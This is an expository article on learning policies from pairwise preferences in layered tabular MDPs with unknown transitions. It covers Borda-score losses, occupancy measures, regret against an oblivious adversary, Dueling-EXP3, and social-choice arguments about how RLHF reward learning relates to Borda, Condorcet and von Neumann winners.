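# Learning policies from pairwise preferences with Borda scores: regret bounds when transitions are unknown

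## What does the learner see, what does it choose, and how is its regret measured?

Reinforcement learning studies how a program, called the learner, can improve its decisions by acting repeatedly and observing what follows. In the standard version, the learner receives a number after each decision, either a reward or a loss. Often nobody can supply that number, but people may still be able to compare options. For example, a person who chooses one of two films shows a preference without rating either. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the learner receives only such comparisons.

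The simplest problem of this kind is the dueling bandit, in which the learner repeatedly picks two options from a fixed list and observes which one wins. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) studies a version in which preferences may change arbitrarily from round to round, as they might in film recommendation, where tastes shift by the day and the hour. *Reinforcement Learning from Adversarial Preferences in Tabular MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) drops the dueling bandit's assumption that the chosen pair has no effect on the situation the learner faces next. Its learner moves through a sequence of states, compares two options at each, and reaches a next state that may depend on the pair it compared. This model is called a state-wise preference-based Markov decision process (state-wise PbMDP). An October 2026 revision of the paper, under a new title, gives new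 algorithms and tighter bounds that supersede those in the first version.

### States, layers and pairs

The learner plays T episodes, each a run of H steps, in an environment with S states. H is called the horizon. The setting is "tabular", meaning the states are few enough to list and the learner can't infer anything about one state from what it knows about another.

The states fall into H + 1 layers. Layer 0 contains only the start state s₀, and the last layer contains only a terminal state, where the episode ends. Each decision moves the learner from a state in layer h to one in layer h + 1, so in each episode it visits exactly one state per layer and makes exactly H decisions. By convention, S doesn't count the terminal state, so H is never larger than S.

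Layering loses no generality, because one can treat a state s that recurs in the original problem as a separate state at each step h. This can increase the number of states by a factor of H, which matters when applying a bound containing S to a problem that was not originally layered. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) make the same assumption in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* and say that it mainly simplifies the notation and analysis.

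At every nonterminal state, the learner can compare the same K options, called arms. Its action is an ordered pair of arms (i, j), where i and j may be the same, so there are A = K² actions. The transition kernel P gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after selecting pair a at state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and pair, and they stay the same in all T episodes.

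Preferences, by contrast, may change between episodes. In each episode t, each state s has a K-by-K preference matrix whose entry Wₜ(s; i, j) is the probability that arm i is preferred to arm j. The only requirement is that Wₜ(s; i, j) and Wₜ(s; j, i) add up to one, which makes every diagonal entry 1/2. Preferences may be cyclic, with arm 1 usually beating arm 2, arm 2 beating arm 3 and arm 3 beating arm 1. The requirement rules out a bias toward the option on the left, which does occur on real screens, because an arm's chance of winning must be the same in either position. The transition kernel doesn't have to be symmetric in this way, so the order of a pair may affect which state the learner reaches next.

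### One episode, step by step

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of selecting each pair of arms a in each state s. Because it assigns probabilities to pairs, the learner need not draw the two arms independently.

1. Before the first episode, the environment fixes the preference matrices of all states for all T episodes.
2. At the start of episode t, the learner chooses a policy πₜ on the basis of what it observed in earlier episodes.
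3. Beginning at s₀, the learner draws a pair (i, j) at the current state s according to πₜ.
4. It observes one binary outcome, which is 1 with probability Wₜ(s; i, j), meaning that arm i won, and 0 otherwise.
5. The environment draws the next state from the kernel, given s and the pair. The learner sees that state and returns to step 3, until it reaches the terminal state.

After an episode, the learner has a record of H visited states, H pairs of arms and H bits. It has also incurred a loss ℓₜ(s, a) between 0 and 1 at each visited state, but it never sees this loss. The state's preference matrix determines the Borda scores of the two arms, and these scores determine the loss. An arm's Borda score is the probability that it is preferred to an opponent drawn uniformly at random from all arms.

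In the better-studied problem that Jin and colleagues treat, the learner observes the loss of every state and action it visits. Here the loss is hidden, and the binary outcome is not even a noisy observation of it. For example, when the learner pairs arm 1 with itself, the outcome is a fair coin toss whatever the preferences are, but the loss of that pair depends on how arm 1 fares against every other arm.

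Feedback in this model consists of state-wise comparisons. The learner runs one policy, selects two arms at each state and receives one bit per visited state. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) uses trajectory comparisons instead. Its learner runs two policies, each selecting one arm per state, and receives one bit for the whole episode, indicating which of the two complete sequences of states and actions was preferred. Because the feedback differs, results for one kind do not carry over to the other.

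### A two-item interface

For example, an interface might show a user two screens in a row, each with two items side by side. The user is in the state "start" at the first screen, is either "engaged" or "idle" at the second, and then leaves. Here H = 2, S = 3, K = 2 and A = 4. From "start", the pair (1, 1), which shows item 1 in both positions, leads to "engaged" with probability 0.3. The pair (1, 2), which shows the two different items, leads there with probability 0.8. The pair (2, 1) has the same effect as (1, 2), and (2, 2) has the same effect as (1, 1). A policy that chooses (1, 1) and (1, 2) with equal probability visits "engaged" with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55, and "idle" with probability 0.45.

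To add losses to the example, suppose for now that tastes are the same in every episode, with the probabilities below. The last three columns follow from the first by the Borda rule.

| State | Probability that item 1 is preferred to item 2 | Loss of (1, 1) | Loss of (1, 2) or (2, 1) | Loss of (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| engaged | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
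| idle | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the first screen were the only one, the best choice would be (1, 1), which pairs the better item with itself. Measuring the effect of the second screen requires a way to count later losses.

### Value functions and Q-functions

The value function V(s; π, ℓ) is the expected total loss from state s to the end of the episode when the learner follows policy π and the losses are ℓ. The Q-function Q(s, a; π, ℓ) is the same quantity when the learner first selects pair a at s and follows π from the next state onward. Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs*, define the two through each other. The value of the terminal state is zero, and everywhere else

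V(s; π, ℓ) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a; π, ℓ), summed over pairs a,

Q(s, a; π, ℓ) = ℓ(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′; π, ℓ), summed over next states s′.

Because transitions only go forward, one pass from the last layer back to the first computes both functions. Their values lie between 0 and H, since an episode contains at most H losses, each at most 1.

Take the policy that shows (1, 1) on the second screen. Its value is 0.30 at "engaged" and 0.50 at "idle". At "start" the two pairs then compare as follows:

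Q(start, (1, 1)) = 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.89,

Q(start, (1, 2)) = 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.84.

The pair (1, 2) is worse by 0.05 on the first screen and better by 0.10 on the second. A learner that looked only at the first comparison would choose the wrong pair even if it knew the preferences perfectly. The policy that mixes the two pairs equally has value 0.865 at "start", halfway between the values of the two pairs.

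### Regret against an adversary fixed in advance

Total loss by itself is a poor measure of learning, because some preference sequences leave every policy with a high loss. The usual remedy is to compare the learner with the best it could have done by committing to one policy from the beginning. Writing ℓₜ for the losses of episode t, the regret after T episodes is

Reg_T = Σ V(s₀; πₜ, ℓₜ) − min Σ V(s₀; π, ℓₜ),

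where both sums run over the T episodes and the minimum runs over all policies π. The minimising policy, written π⋆, is the best single policy in hindsight. Finding it requires the preferences of all T episodes, which the learner never has.

Regret can be at most HT, and if a learner never improves, its regret may well grow in proportion to T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss per episode approaches or falls below that of π⋆. In the interface example, the best policy shows (1, 2) and then (1, 1), for a loss of 0.84 per episode. A learner that used the equal mixture throughout would have a loss of 0.865 per episode, so its regret would be 0.025 per episode, or 25 after 1,000 episodes.

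The benchmark, the best fixed policy, gets weaker when the user's tastes change. Suppose that in the second half of those thousand episodes an engaged user prefers item 2 with probability 0.9, with everything else unchanged. Over the whole period, every pair at "engaged" now has an average loss of 0.50, the same as at "idle", so a fixed policy gains nothing from engaging the user. The best one shows (1, 1) on the first screen and loses an average of 0.95 per episode. A learner that switched items at exactly the right moment would lose 0.84 in every episode and finish with a regret of −110. Low regret therefore guarantees that the learner does about as well as the best fixed policy, which may itself do badly, but not that it follows every change in taste. Regret is also not the only way to evaluate policies using preferences. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision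 Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average.

The literature calls the source of the changing preferences an adversary because the guarantees must hold in the worst case, for every sequence of preference matrices, including one designed with full knowledge of the learner's algorithm. Tsuchiya and colleagues assume an oblivious adversary, which fixes the whole sequence before the first episode. It may know the algorithm's code, but unlike an adaptive adversary, it cannot react to the learner's random draws or to the pairs the learner showed.

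*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) explains why the distinction affects the meaning of regret. Suppose an adversary assigns a loss of 1 to every action in every later round if the player's first action is y, and a loss of 0 otherwise. A player who starts with y loses in every later round but has zero regret, because the standard formula calculates every alternative's loss using the losses that followed y, even for alternatives that start with a different action. This problem doesn't arise with an oblivious adversary, because the preferences would have been the same under any policy. The second sum in the regret formula is then the loss that π⋆ would have incurred.

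Other work on changing losses, however, lets an episode's loss function depend on what happened in earlier episodes. Jin and colleagues allow this, as do Li and colleagues, who exclude only the learner's fresh randomness in the current episode. In the interface example, the oblivious assumption means that tastes may drift with the season or the news but not in response to what the interface showed last week. Within an episode, the user responds to what appears on the screen, and the change of state represents that response. The next episode begins again at "start". The model does not cover a recommender that slowly reshapes its users' preferences over many visits.

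Once the adversary has fixed its sequence, the regret is random only through the learner's own draws, the comparison outcomes it sees and the states it reaches, all of which affect the policies πₜ it chooses later. Tsuchiya and colleagues bound the expected value of the regret over this randomness.

### Occupancy measures

In the regret formula, the expected loss of an episode is not a linear function of the policy's probabilities. In the interface, let x be the probability of showing (1, 2) rather than (1, 1) at "start", and let y be the same probability at "engaged". The learner reaches "engaged" with probability 0.3 + 0.5x, and its expected loss there is 0.30 + 0.20y. Multiplying these gives a term in xy. With a longer horizon, the products have one factor for every layer, and the choice at one state changes how much the choices at all later states matter.

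A change of variables removes the products. The occupancy measure q(s, a) of a policy is the probability, under that policy and the transition kernel, that an episode visits state s and selects pair a there. Summing over pairs gives q(s), the probability of visiting s at all, and q(s, a) = q(s) π(a | s). Zimin and Neu, in *Online Learning in Episodic Markovian Decision Processes by Relative Entropy Policy Search*, used this description to treat episodic problems whose losses change between episodes. They compute the measure layer by layer. The start state has q(s₀) = 1, and each later state collects the probability that flows into it:

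q(s′) = Σ q(s, a) P(s′ | s, a), summed over the states s of the previous layer and all pairs a.

For the equal mixture in the example, q is 0.5 for each of (1, 1) and (1, 2) at "start", and the rule gives 0.55 for "engaged" and 0.45 for "idle". The learner passes through each layer exactly once, so the probabilities in each layer sum to one and the occupancy measure sums to H over the whole episode.

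Expected loss now takes a simple form. At the step in layer h, the learner is at state s and selects pair a with probability q(s, a), and it then loses ℓ(s, a). The expected loss of that step is the sum of q(s, a) ℓ(s, a) over the states of the layer and all pairs. Each state belongs to exactly one layer, so adding up the H steps gives a single sum over all states and pairs:

V(s₀; π, ℓ) = Σ q(s, a) ℓ(s, a) = ⟨q, ℓ⟩.

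The right-hand side is an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. It is linear in q and depends on the kernel and the policy only through q. For the equal mixture followed by (1, 1) on the second screen, it gives 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.865, which matches the value function.

Let qₜ be the occupancy measure of the learner's policy in episode t, and q⋆ that of the best single policy. The regret becomes

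Reg_T = Σ ⟨qₜ − q⋆, ℓₜ⟩, summed over the T episodes.

In the example, the mixture and the best policy differ by +0.5 and −0.5 on the two pairs at "start", by −0.25 on (1, 1) at "engaged", and by +0.25 on (1, 1) at "idle". Multiplying these differences by the losses and adding the results gives 0.225 − 0.25 − 0.075 + 0.125 = 0.025, which is again the regret per episode.

An occupancy measure determines its policy through π(a | s) = q(s, a) / q(s) wherever q(s) is positive. At a state the policy never visits, its choice has no effect on the loss. For a fixed kernel, the possible occupancy measures are exactly the nonnegative lists of numbers that start with total probability one at s₀ and obey the flow rule at every later state. These conditions are linear, so the set is a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. The average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure,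 and a linear loss reaches its minimum at a corner. The corners correspond to policies that select one fixed pair at each state, so the best single policy in hindsight does not need to randomise.

This turns the sequence of T decision problems with changing preferences into an instance of online linear optimisation, in which one repeatedly chooses a point in a convex set and then incurs a loss that is linear in the point. General methods exist for this problem. Linearity also lets the learner use estimated losses. If a random estimate of ℓₜ is correct on average given the past, then so is its inner product with any occupancy measure fixed before the episode begins. This holds for qₜ because the learner commits to its policy first, and for q⋆ because the adversary is oblivious, so q⋆ does not depend on random events during learning. The regret proofs of Tsuchiya and colleagues rely on both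 facts.

A policy's occupancy measure also depends on the transition kernel, so Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, write it as a function of both kernel and policy. A learner that knows the kernel can compute the 0.55 before it shows users anything. Otherwise, it has to estimate the 0.3 and the 0.8 from the users it has already met. If it estimates that (1, 2) leads to "engaged" with probability 0.6, it will calculate 0.45 for the same policy's visits. Jin and colleagues note that even when the learner observes the losses of the pairs it selects, not knowing the kernel leaves it without two things needed for the reduction to online linear optimisation: the set it should choose from and the full list of losses. With state-wise comparisons, it doesn't observe even the losses of the pairs it selected.

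## Why value options by their Borda scores?

There is more than one way to turn a preference matrix into a loss for every pair. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, October 2026 revision) uses the Borda score, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who advocated the corresponding voting rule in the eighteenth century.

### The score and the loss

At state s in episode t, the Borda score of arm i (its chance of beating a random opponent) is

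Bₜ(s, i) = (1/K) Σ Wₜ(s; i, j), summed over all K arms j.

The opponent may be arm i itself, which contributes 1/2 to the sum. The scores at a state always average 1/2, because one arm's win is another's loss. The Borda loss of a pair is one minus the average score of its two arms:

ℓₜ(s, (i, j)) = 1 − ½ (Bₜ(s, i) + Bₜ(s, j)).

The loss of (i, j) is the average of the losses of (i, i) and (j, j), so showing the highest-scoring arm twice gives the smallest loss at that state.

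Tsuchiya and colleagues write the same loss as minus the average of the two arms' shifted scores, bₜ(s, i) = Bₜ(s, i) − 1, which lie between −1 and 0. Saha and colleagues use "shifted" differently, for a score that averages over all K arms instead of the K − 1 other arms. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, note that including the arm itself in the average multiplies every gap between two arms by (K − 1)/K, so the ranking stays the same and the regret changes by at most a factor of two. They also add the shortfalls of the two arms, whereas the other papers average them, and this doubles the regret. These constants matter only when comparing exact bounds across papers.

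### Three arms in a cycle

Suppose that in some state arm 1 beats arm 2 with probability 0.9, arm 2 beats arm 3 with probability 0.9, and arm 3 beats arm 1 with probability 0.6.

| Arm | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Borda score | Loss when shown twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Every arm loses to another arm, yet the Borda scores give a clear order. Arm 1 ranks first because its large win over arm 2 outweighs its narrow defeat by arm 3. The best pair is (1, 1), with a loss of 0.4, while the pair (1, 2) has a loss of 0.45.

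### Other ways to choose a winner

Most dueling bandit algorithms assume that there is a Condorcet winner, an arm that beats every other arm with probability above 1/2. The example has none, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that this is possible only when preferences contain a cycle. A Condorcet winner can still exist when there is a cycle among weaker arms, because it can beat them all. Saha and colleagues also object to the assumption when preferences change between rounds. If one arm had to be the Condorcet winner in every round, the adversary would have to favour it throughout, and there would be little point in letting preferences change.

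Even when a Condorcet winner exists, it may not have the highest Borda score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But across all five people's pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest Borda score. Nobody ranks red last, while two people rank blue last. Voting theorists have long disagreed about whether red is a sensible compromise or unfair to the majority.

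A stronger assumption is that each arm i has a numerical utility u(i), and that an arm's chance of winning rises with its advantage in utility. In the Bradley–Terry model, for instance, arm i beats arm j with probability 1/(1 + e^−(u(i) − u(j))). Any such model rules out cycles like the one in the example, which would require u(1) > u(2) > u(3) > u(1). The first papers on dueling bandits assumed this kind of consistent ranking, as does the usual way of training language models on human comparisons. Wu and colleagues point out that cycles can occur even among basketball teams. If a utility does exist, choosing the arm with the highest Borda score also chooses the arm with the highest utility.

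The von Neumann winner avoids both assumptions by randomising. It is a list of probabilities p(i) such that an arm drawn from it wins at least half the time against any fixed arm j:

Σ p(i) W(i, j) ≥ 1/2 for every j, summed over arms i.

The minimax theorem of game theory guarantees that such a list exists for any preference matrix. In the cyclic example, it assigns arms 1, 2 and 3 probabilities 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9, and an arm drawn with these probabilities wins half the time against each of the three. If a Condorcet winner exists, all the probability goes to that arm. Dudík and colleagues used this solution for dueling bandits in 2015, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) identifies it with an older voting rule, Fishburn's maximal lotteries. Nash learning from human feedback also targets this solution, with whole policies in place of arms.

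Borda scores and the von Neumann winner criterion can favor very different choices. The mixture above has an average Borda score of 0.5, no better than picking an arm at random. It gives arm 3, which has the lowest score, four times the probability of arm 2. Always choosing arm 1 is best by Borda score, but arm 1 loses to arm 3 in 60% of comparisons.

### What happens when an arm is copied

The main objection to the Borda score is that it depends on which other arms happen to be on the list. Suppose that a catalogue in the cyclic example lists arm 3 twice, so that a fourth arm has exactly the same chances as arm 3 and ties with it. Arm 1 loses narrowly to arm 3, and now that narrow defeat counts twice. Arm 2 usually beats arm 3, and that counts twice as well:

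B(1) = (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.55,

B(2) = (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.60.

Arm 3 and its copy each score 0.425. The best pair is now (2, 2), although preferences among the original arms haven't changed and arm 1 still beats arm 2 nine times in ten.

Borda lacks a property that voting theorists call independence of clones. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives Tideman's formal definition. A set of candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. Independence requires that removing one clone never change which outsider wins or whether the winner comes from the set. The von Neumann winner meets this requirement for exact copies. In the example, arm 3 and its copy split the 4/9 between them. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that adding a near-copy can change the von Neumann winner, however similar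 the two options are.

| Rule | Choice among the three arms | Choice after copying arm 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | none | none |
| Von Neumann winner | 4/9, 1/9, 4/9 | the same, with arm 3's share split |
| Most majority wins (Copeland) | three-way tie | arm 2 |
| Borda score | arm 1 | arm 2 |

Drawing the opponent less often from groups of similar arms can repair the Borda score. If arm 3 and its copy each have weight 1/6, and arms 1 and 2 each have weight 1/3, the scores of the first three arms return to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Halpern and colleagues describe a version for language models that weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses nearest to it. If preferences are suitably smooth, adding a near-copy then barely changes the learned rewards. But the method requires choosing a measure of distance between responses.

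The regret bounds of Tsuchiya and colleagues hold for any fixed list of arms, with or without copies, so a learner can have low regret and still optimize the wrong objective if the list is badly chosen.

### Reward learning as a Borda count

Many developers of language models already use something close to a Borda count. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward function to the pooled comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, then train the language model to produce responses with high reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted reward ranks responses in the same order as their Borda scores, even when the people comparing them disagree.

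The theorem has four conditions: unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a reward function that can take any value for any response, and a small penalty on large rewards, which ensures that a unique best fit exists. The reason it holds is simple. At the best fit, the derivative of the fitting error with respect to each response's reward r(a) is zero. Ignoring the penalty, this means that the model's average predicted win rate for each response equals its actual average win rate:

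B(a) = average over all b of 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a higher score means a higher reward. The penalty adds another term that increases with r(a). Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo's work on tournaments.

Fitting the cyclic example this way, without the penalty, gives arms 1, 2 and 3 rewards of about 0.42, 0 and −0.42. The model then predicts that arm 1 beats arm 3 in 70% of comparisons and arm 2 in 60%, but the true figures are 40% and 90%. Although both predictions are off by 30 percentage points, each arm's average predicted win rate exactly matches its Borda score.

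A Borda ranking may differ from a ranking by average utility, because comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option a below 0.8 always had utility a, while an option above 0.8 had utility 2a or 0, depending on a hidden, fair coin toss. Option 0.9 therefore had a higher average utility than option 0.7 but a lower Borda score (0.5 against 0.8). The rewards they learned closely followed the Borda scores. They also proved that no deterministic method given only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, so replacing Borda with another rule would not fully solve the problem.

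Borda counts also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the colour example, if the three people who like blue best pretend to prefer green to red, red falls to 4 wins and blue comes first with 6.

The theorem concerns a ranking of single responses, so it is less informative about decisions over several steps. There, two sets of rewards with the same order at every state can still have different optimal policies. In a state-wise PbMDP the objective is the Borda loss, and the size of the losses matters as well as their order.

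### Is Borda the right rule for human preferences?

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 debate whether RLHF behaves like a Borda count in practice, and whether that is bad. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, observe that developers often pay only one person to judge each pair, so every recorded win probability is 0 or 1. A response that beats all others in such data has the highest possible Borda score, so reward learning ranks it first. This removes the conflict between Borda and Condorcet within the recorded labels. This defence of RLHF seems weaker when people disagree, because different labellers could have produced a different winner.

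Xiao and colleagues show that if several people judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority verdict, reward learning follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. Blue would then win the colour example. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems use majority labels. They also stress the condition that the reward function be unrestricted. A reward that is a linear function of fixed features can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

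*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a rule can lose. In its model, each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and makes noisy Bradley–Terry choices, and a parameter β sets how closely the choices follow the utilities. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the rule achieves. For large β, Borda's distortion is at least about β and at most proportional to β², while that of maximal lotteries is about β/2. No rule can do better than maximal lotteries when each person makes only one comparison. This is an argument against Borda, though distortion describes the worst population, not a typical one.

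The same paper found a larger gap when training must also keep the language model close to its starting point. The distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the original paper, gives a more favourable analysis of RLHF with clipped rewards. It finds that RLHF can achieve nearly the best possible average utility if the compared responses come from the same distribution as the starting model's outputs. If they don't, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* proves that keeping the model close to its starting point improves the formal properties of the von Neumann winner, while Borda still fails key ones.

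### Why a linear score helps when preferences change

For the problem Tsuchiya and colleagues study, the best argument for Borda scores is practical. The learner gets at most one bit of information about a state's preference matrix before preferences may change.

One comparison can estimate an arm's Borda score without bias, because arm i beats an opponent drawn uniformly at random with probability exactly B(i). This is possible because the Borda score is linear in the win probabilities. If the learner compares arms i and j and records f(1) when i wins and f(0) when it loses, the average recorded value is f(0) + (f(1) − f(0)) W(i, j), which is linear in the win probability for any f. A Copeland count jumps when a win probability crosses 1/2, and no way of scoring a single comparison has that jump in its average. The von Neumann winner isn't linear either. In the cyclic example, arm 1's share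 of 4/9 is a ratio of winning margins, 0.8/(0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2).

If preferences were fixed, a learner could repeat a comparison until it knew whether the probability of one arm beating the other was above or below 1/2. Here, preferences may change between visits, so the learner needs an estimate that is correct on average at each visit and can be summed over episodes. Borda scores can be estimated this way, but only if the learner keeps including arms it may already know to be poor in its comparisons, since every arm's score depends on its results against them.

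## Why do comparisons cost more than observed losses, even with a single state?

If H = 1, each episode is a single round. The learner compares one pair at the start state, and the pair doesn't affect anything that follows, so the state-wise PbMDP is the adversarial dueling bandit of Saha and colleagues.

Even with a single state, regret grows faster with the number of rounds when the learner sees comparisons instead of losses. Minimax regret is the smallest regret that any algorithm can guarantee in the worst case. If the learner selects one of K arms in each of T rounds and sees its loss, minimax regret grows as √(KT). With comparisons and Borda scores, it grows as K^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. For 10 arms and a million rounds, these expressions are about 3,200 and 21,500.

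### Exponential weights with visible losses

Suppose first that the learner selects one arm per round and then sees the losses of all arms. If it always selects the arm with the smallest total loss so far, an adversary can exploit it. For example, suppose there are two arms, with losses of 0.5 for arm 1 and 0 for arm 2 in the first round. In each later round, the arm with the smaller total so far has a loss of 1 and the other has a loss of 0. The arm with the smaller total then changes every round, so the learner's total loss over T rounds is almost T, while each arm's total is only about T/2.

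Follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) avoids this by adding a penalty that keeps the decision spread out. Let L(i) be the total loss of arm i so far. The learner picks the probabilities p(i) that minimise

Σ p(i) L(i) + (1/η) Σ p(i) log p(i), summed over arms i.

The second sum is the negative entropy, which is smallest when all arms are equally likely. The learning rate η controls how quickly the learner moves away from that starting point. The possible lists of probabilities form a simplex, and on a simplex the minimiser has a simple formula. At the minimum, L(i) + (1/η)(log p(i) + 1) must be the same for every arm, so

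p(i) = e^(−ηL(i)) / Σ e^(−ηL(j)), summed over arms j.

This rule, called exponential weights, multiplies an arm's weight by e^(−η) for each extra unit of loss, so a small difference in loss barely changes the probabilities.

FTRL also works with estimated losses. If the estimates ℓ̂ₜ(i) are nonnegative, the learner's estimated regret against any fixed arm is at most

(log K)/η + (η/2) Σ pₜ(i) ℓ̂ₜ(i)², summed over rounds and arms.

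Tsuchiya and colleagues prove a version of this inequality for occupancy measures. The first term comes from starting with equal probabilities, and the second comes from noise in the estimates.

Now suppose the learner sees only the loss of the arm it selects. If it divides that loss by the probability of selecting the arm and records zero for the others, its estimate for each arm is correct on average. The expected square of the estimate can be as large as 1/p(i), which is large for rarely selected arms, but the inequality multiplies it by p(i), which cancels the 1/p(i). The noise therefore adds up to at most K per round, and the best choice of η gives a regret of at most √(2KT log K), or about 6,800 in the example, without any deliberate exploration.

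### Dueling-EXP3

EXP3 is the usual name for exponential weights with losses seen only for selected arms. Saha and colleagues adapt it to comparisons in an algorithm they call Dueling-EXP3. In each round, the learner has a probability q(i) for each arm and takes four steps:

1. It draws two arms, x and y, independently from q. They may be the same arm.
2. It observes the outcome o, which is 1 if x wins and 0 if y wins.
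3. It records o / (K q(x) q(y)) as the estimated Borda score of x, and zero for every other arm.
4. It applies exponential weights to the total estimated scores, so that a higher score means a higher probability. It then mixes the result with the uniform distribution, giving the latter a share γ.

The estimate is correct on average because the pair (i, j) comes up with probability q(i)q(j), and dividing by that probability removes it:

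E[B̂(i)] = Σ q(i) q(j) W(i, j) / (K q(i) q(j)) = (1/K) Σ W(i, j) = B(i), summed over opponents j.

In the earlier example of three arms in a cycle, arm 1 has a score of 0.6. With q equal to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the estimate of that score is 1/(3 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 0.52, if arm 1 is drawn first and wins against itself. If it beats arm 2 instead, the estimate is about 4.17, eight times as large, because that pair is one eighth as likely to be drawn. The average estimate over all draws and outcomes is exactly 0.6.

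The noise in these estimates explains the fourth step. The expected square of the estimate for arm i contains both 1/q(i) and 1/q(j). Multiplying by q(i), as in the FTRL inequality, cancels only the first factor, and the noise per round can be as large as

(1/K) Σ 1/q(j), summed over arms j.

A learner that observes losses can almost stop selecting a poor arm, because a noisy estimate for that arm hardly matters. With pairwise comparisons, results against the poor arm make up 1/K of every arm's Borda score, including the best arm's, so almost never selecting it makes all the other estimates noisier. Mixing in the uniform distribution with weight γ keeps every selection probability q(j) at or above γ/K, which limits the noise to K/γ per round.

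The extra exploration costs at most γ per round, so the regret is at most

γT + (log K)/η + ηKT/γ.

Saha and colleagues set γ = √(ηK), which makes the first and third terms equal, and then choose η to get a bound of 3(K log K)^(1/3)T^(2/3). Their theorem has a 6 instead of the 3 because their scores leave out an arm's comparison with itself. In the example, γ is about 0.028, so roughly 3% of draws are uniform. Each of the three terms is about 28,400, for a total of about 85,000. A single win by one rarely selected arm over another can produce an estimate of up to 12,400 for a score that lies between 0 and 1.

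This bound is on expected regret, but adding a small bonus to each estimate, larger for rarely selected arms, gives the same rate with high probability. Independent draws rely on there being no next state, because otherwise they would change which state the learner reaches. Tsuchiya and colleagues therefore estimate scores from uniform comparisons, and their bound for H = 1 is of the same order.

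### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

A cruder strategy gives the same rate when preferences are fixed and makes the reason easier to see. The learner makes n uniform comparisons, estimates all the Borda scores, and then pairs the apparent best arm with itself for the remaining T − n rounds.

Each uniform comparison can cost a constant amount, because the two arms have an average score of only 1/2. Each arm comes first in about n/K of them, so the error in its estimated score is of order √(K/n). Choosing the wrong arm can cost about that much in every later round. Ignoring constants, the regret is at most

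n + T√(K/n).

The two terms are equal when n = K^(1/3)T^(2/3). For K = 10 and T = 1,000,000:

| Exploratory rounds | Error in scores | Cost of later rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.045 | 45,000 | 50,000 |
| 21,500 | 0.022 | 21,500 | 43,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 10,000 | 110,000 |

This strategy would fail against changing preferences, since the adversary could change them after the learner had committed to an arm. Dueling-EXP3 spreads its exploration over all rounds, but it must still balance the regret from exploring against the errors from exploring too little.

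The rate at which regret grows also determines how quickly the learner improves. Halving the average regret per round takes eight times as many rounds when regret grows as T^(2/3), but only four times as many when it grows as √T.

When losses are observed, a learner can do better than exploring first and committing later. Once it has ruled out the worst arms, it can explore only the good ones, where a wrong choice adds little regret. Wu and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for Borda scores. The learner may still have to compare good arms with bad ones to tell the good ones apart, so the regret from each round of exploration doesn't shrink.

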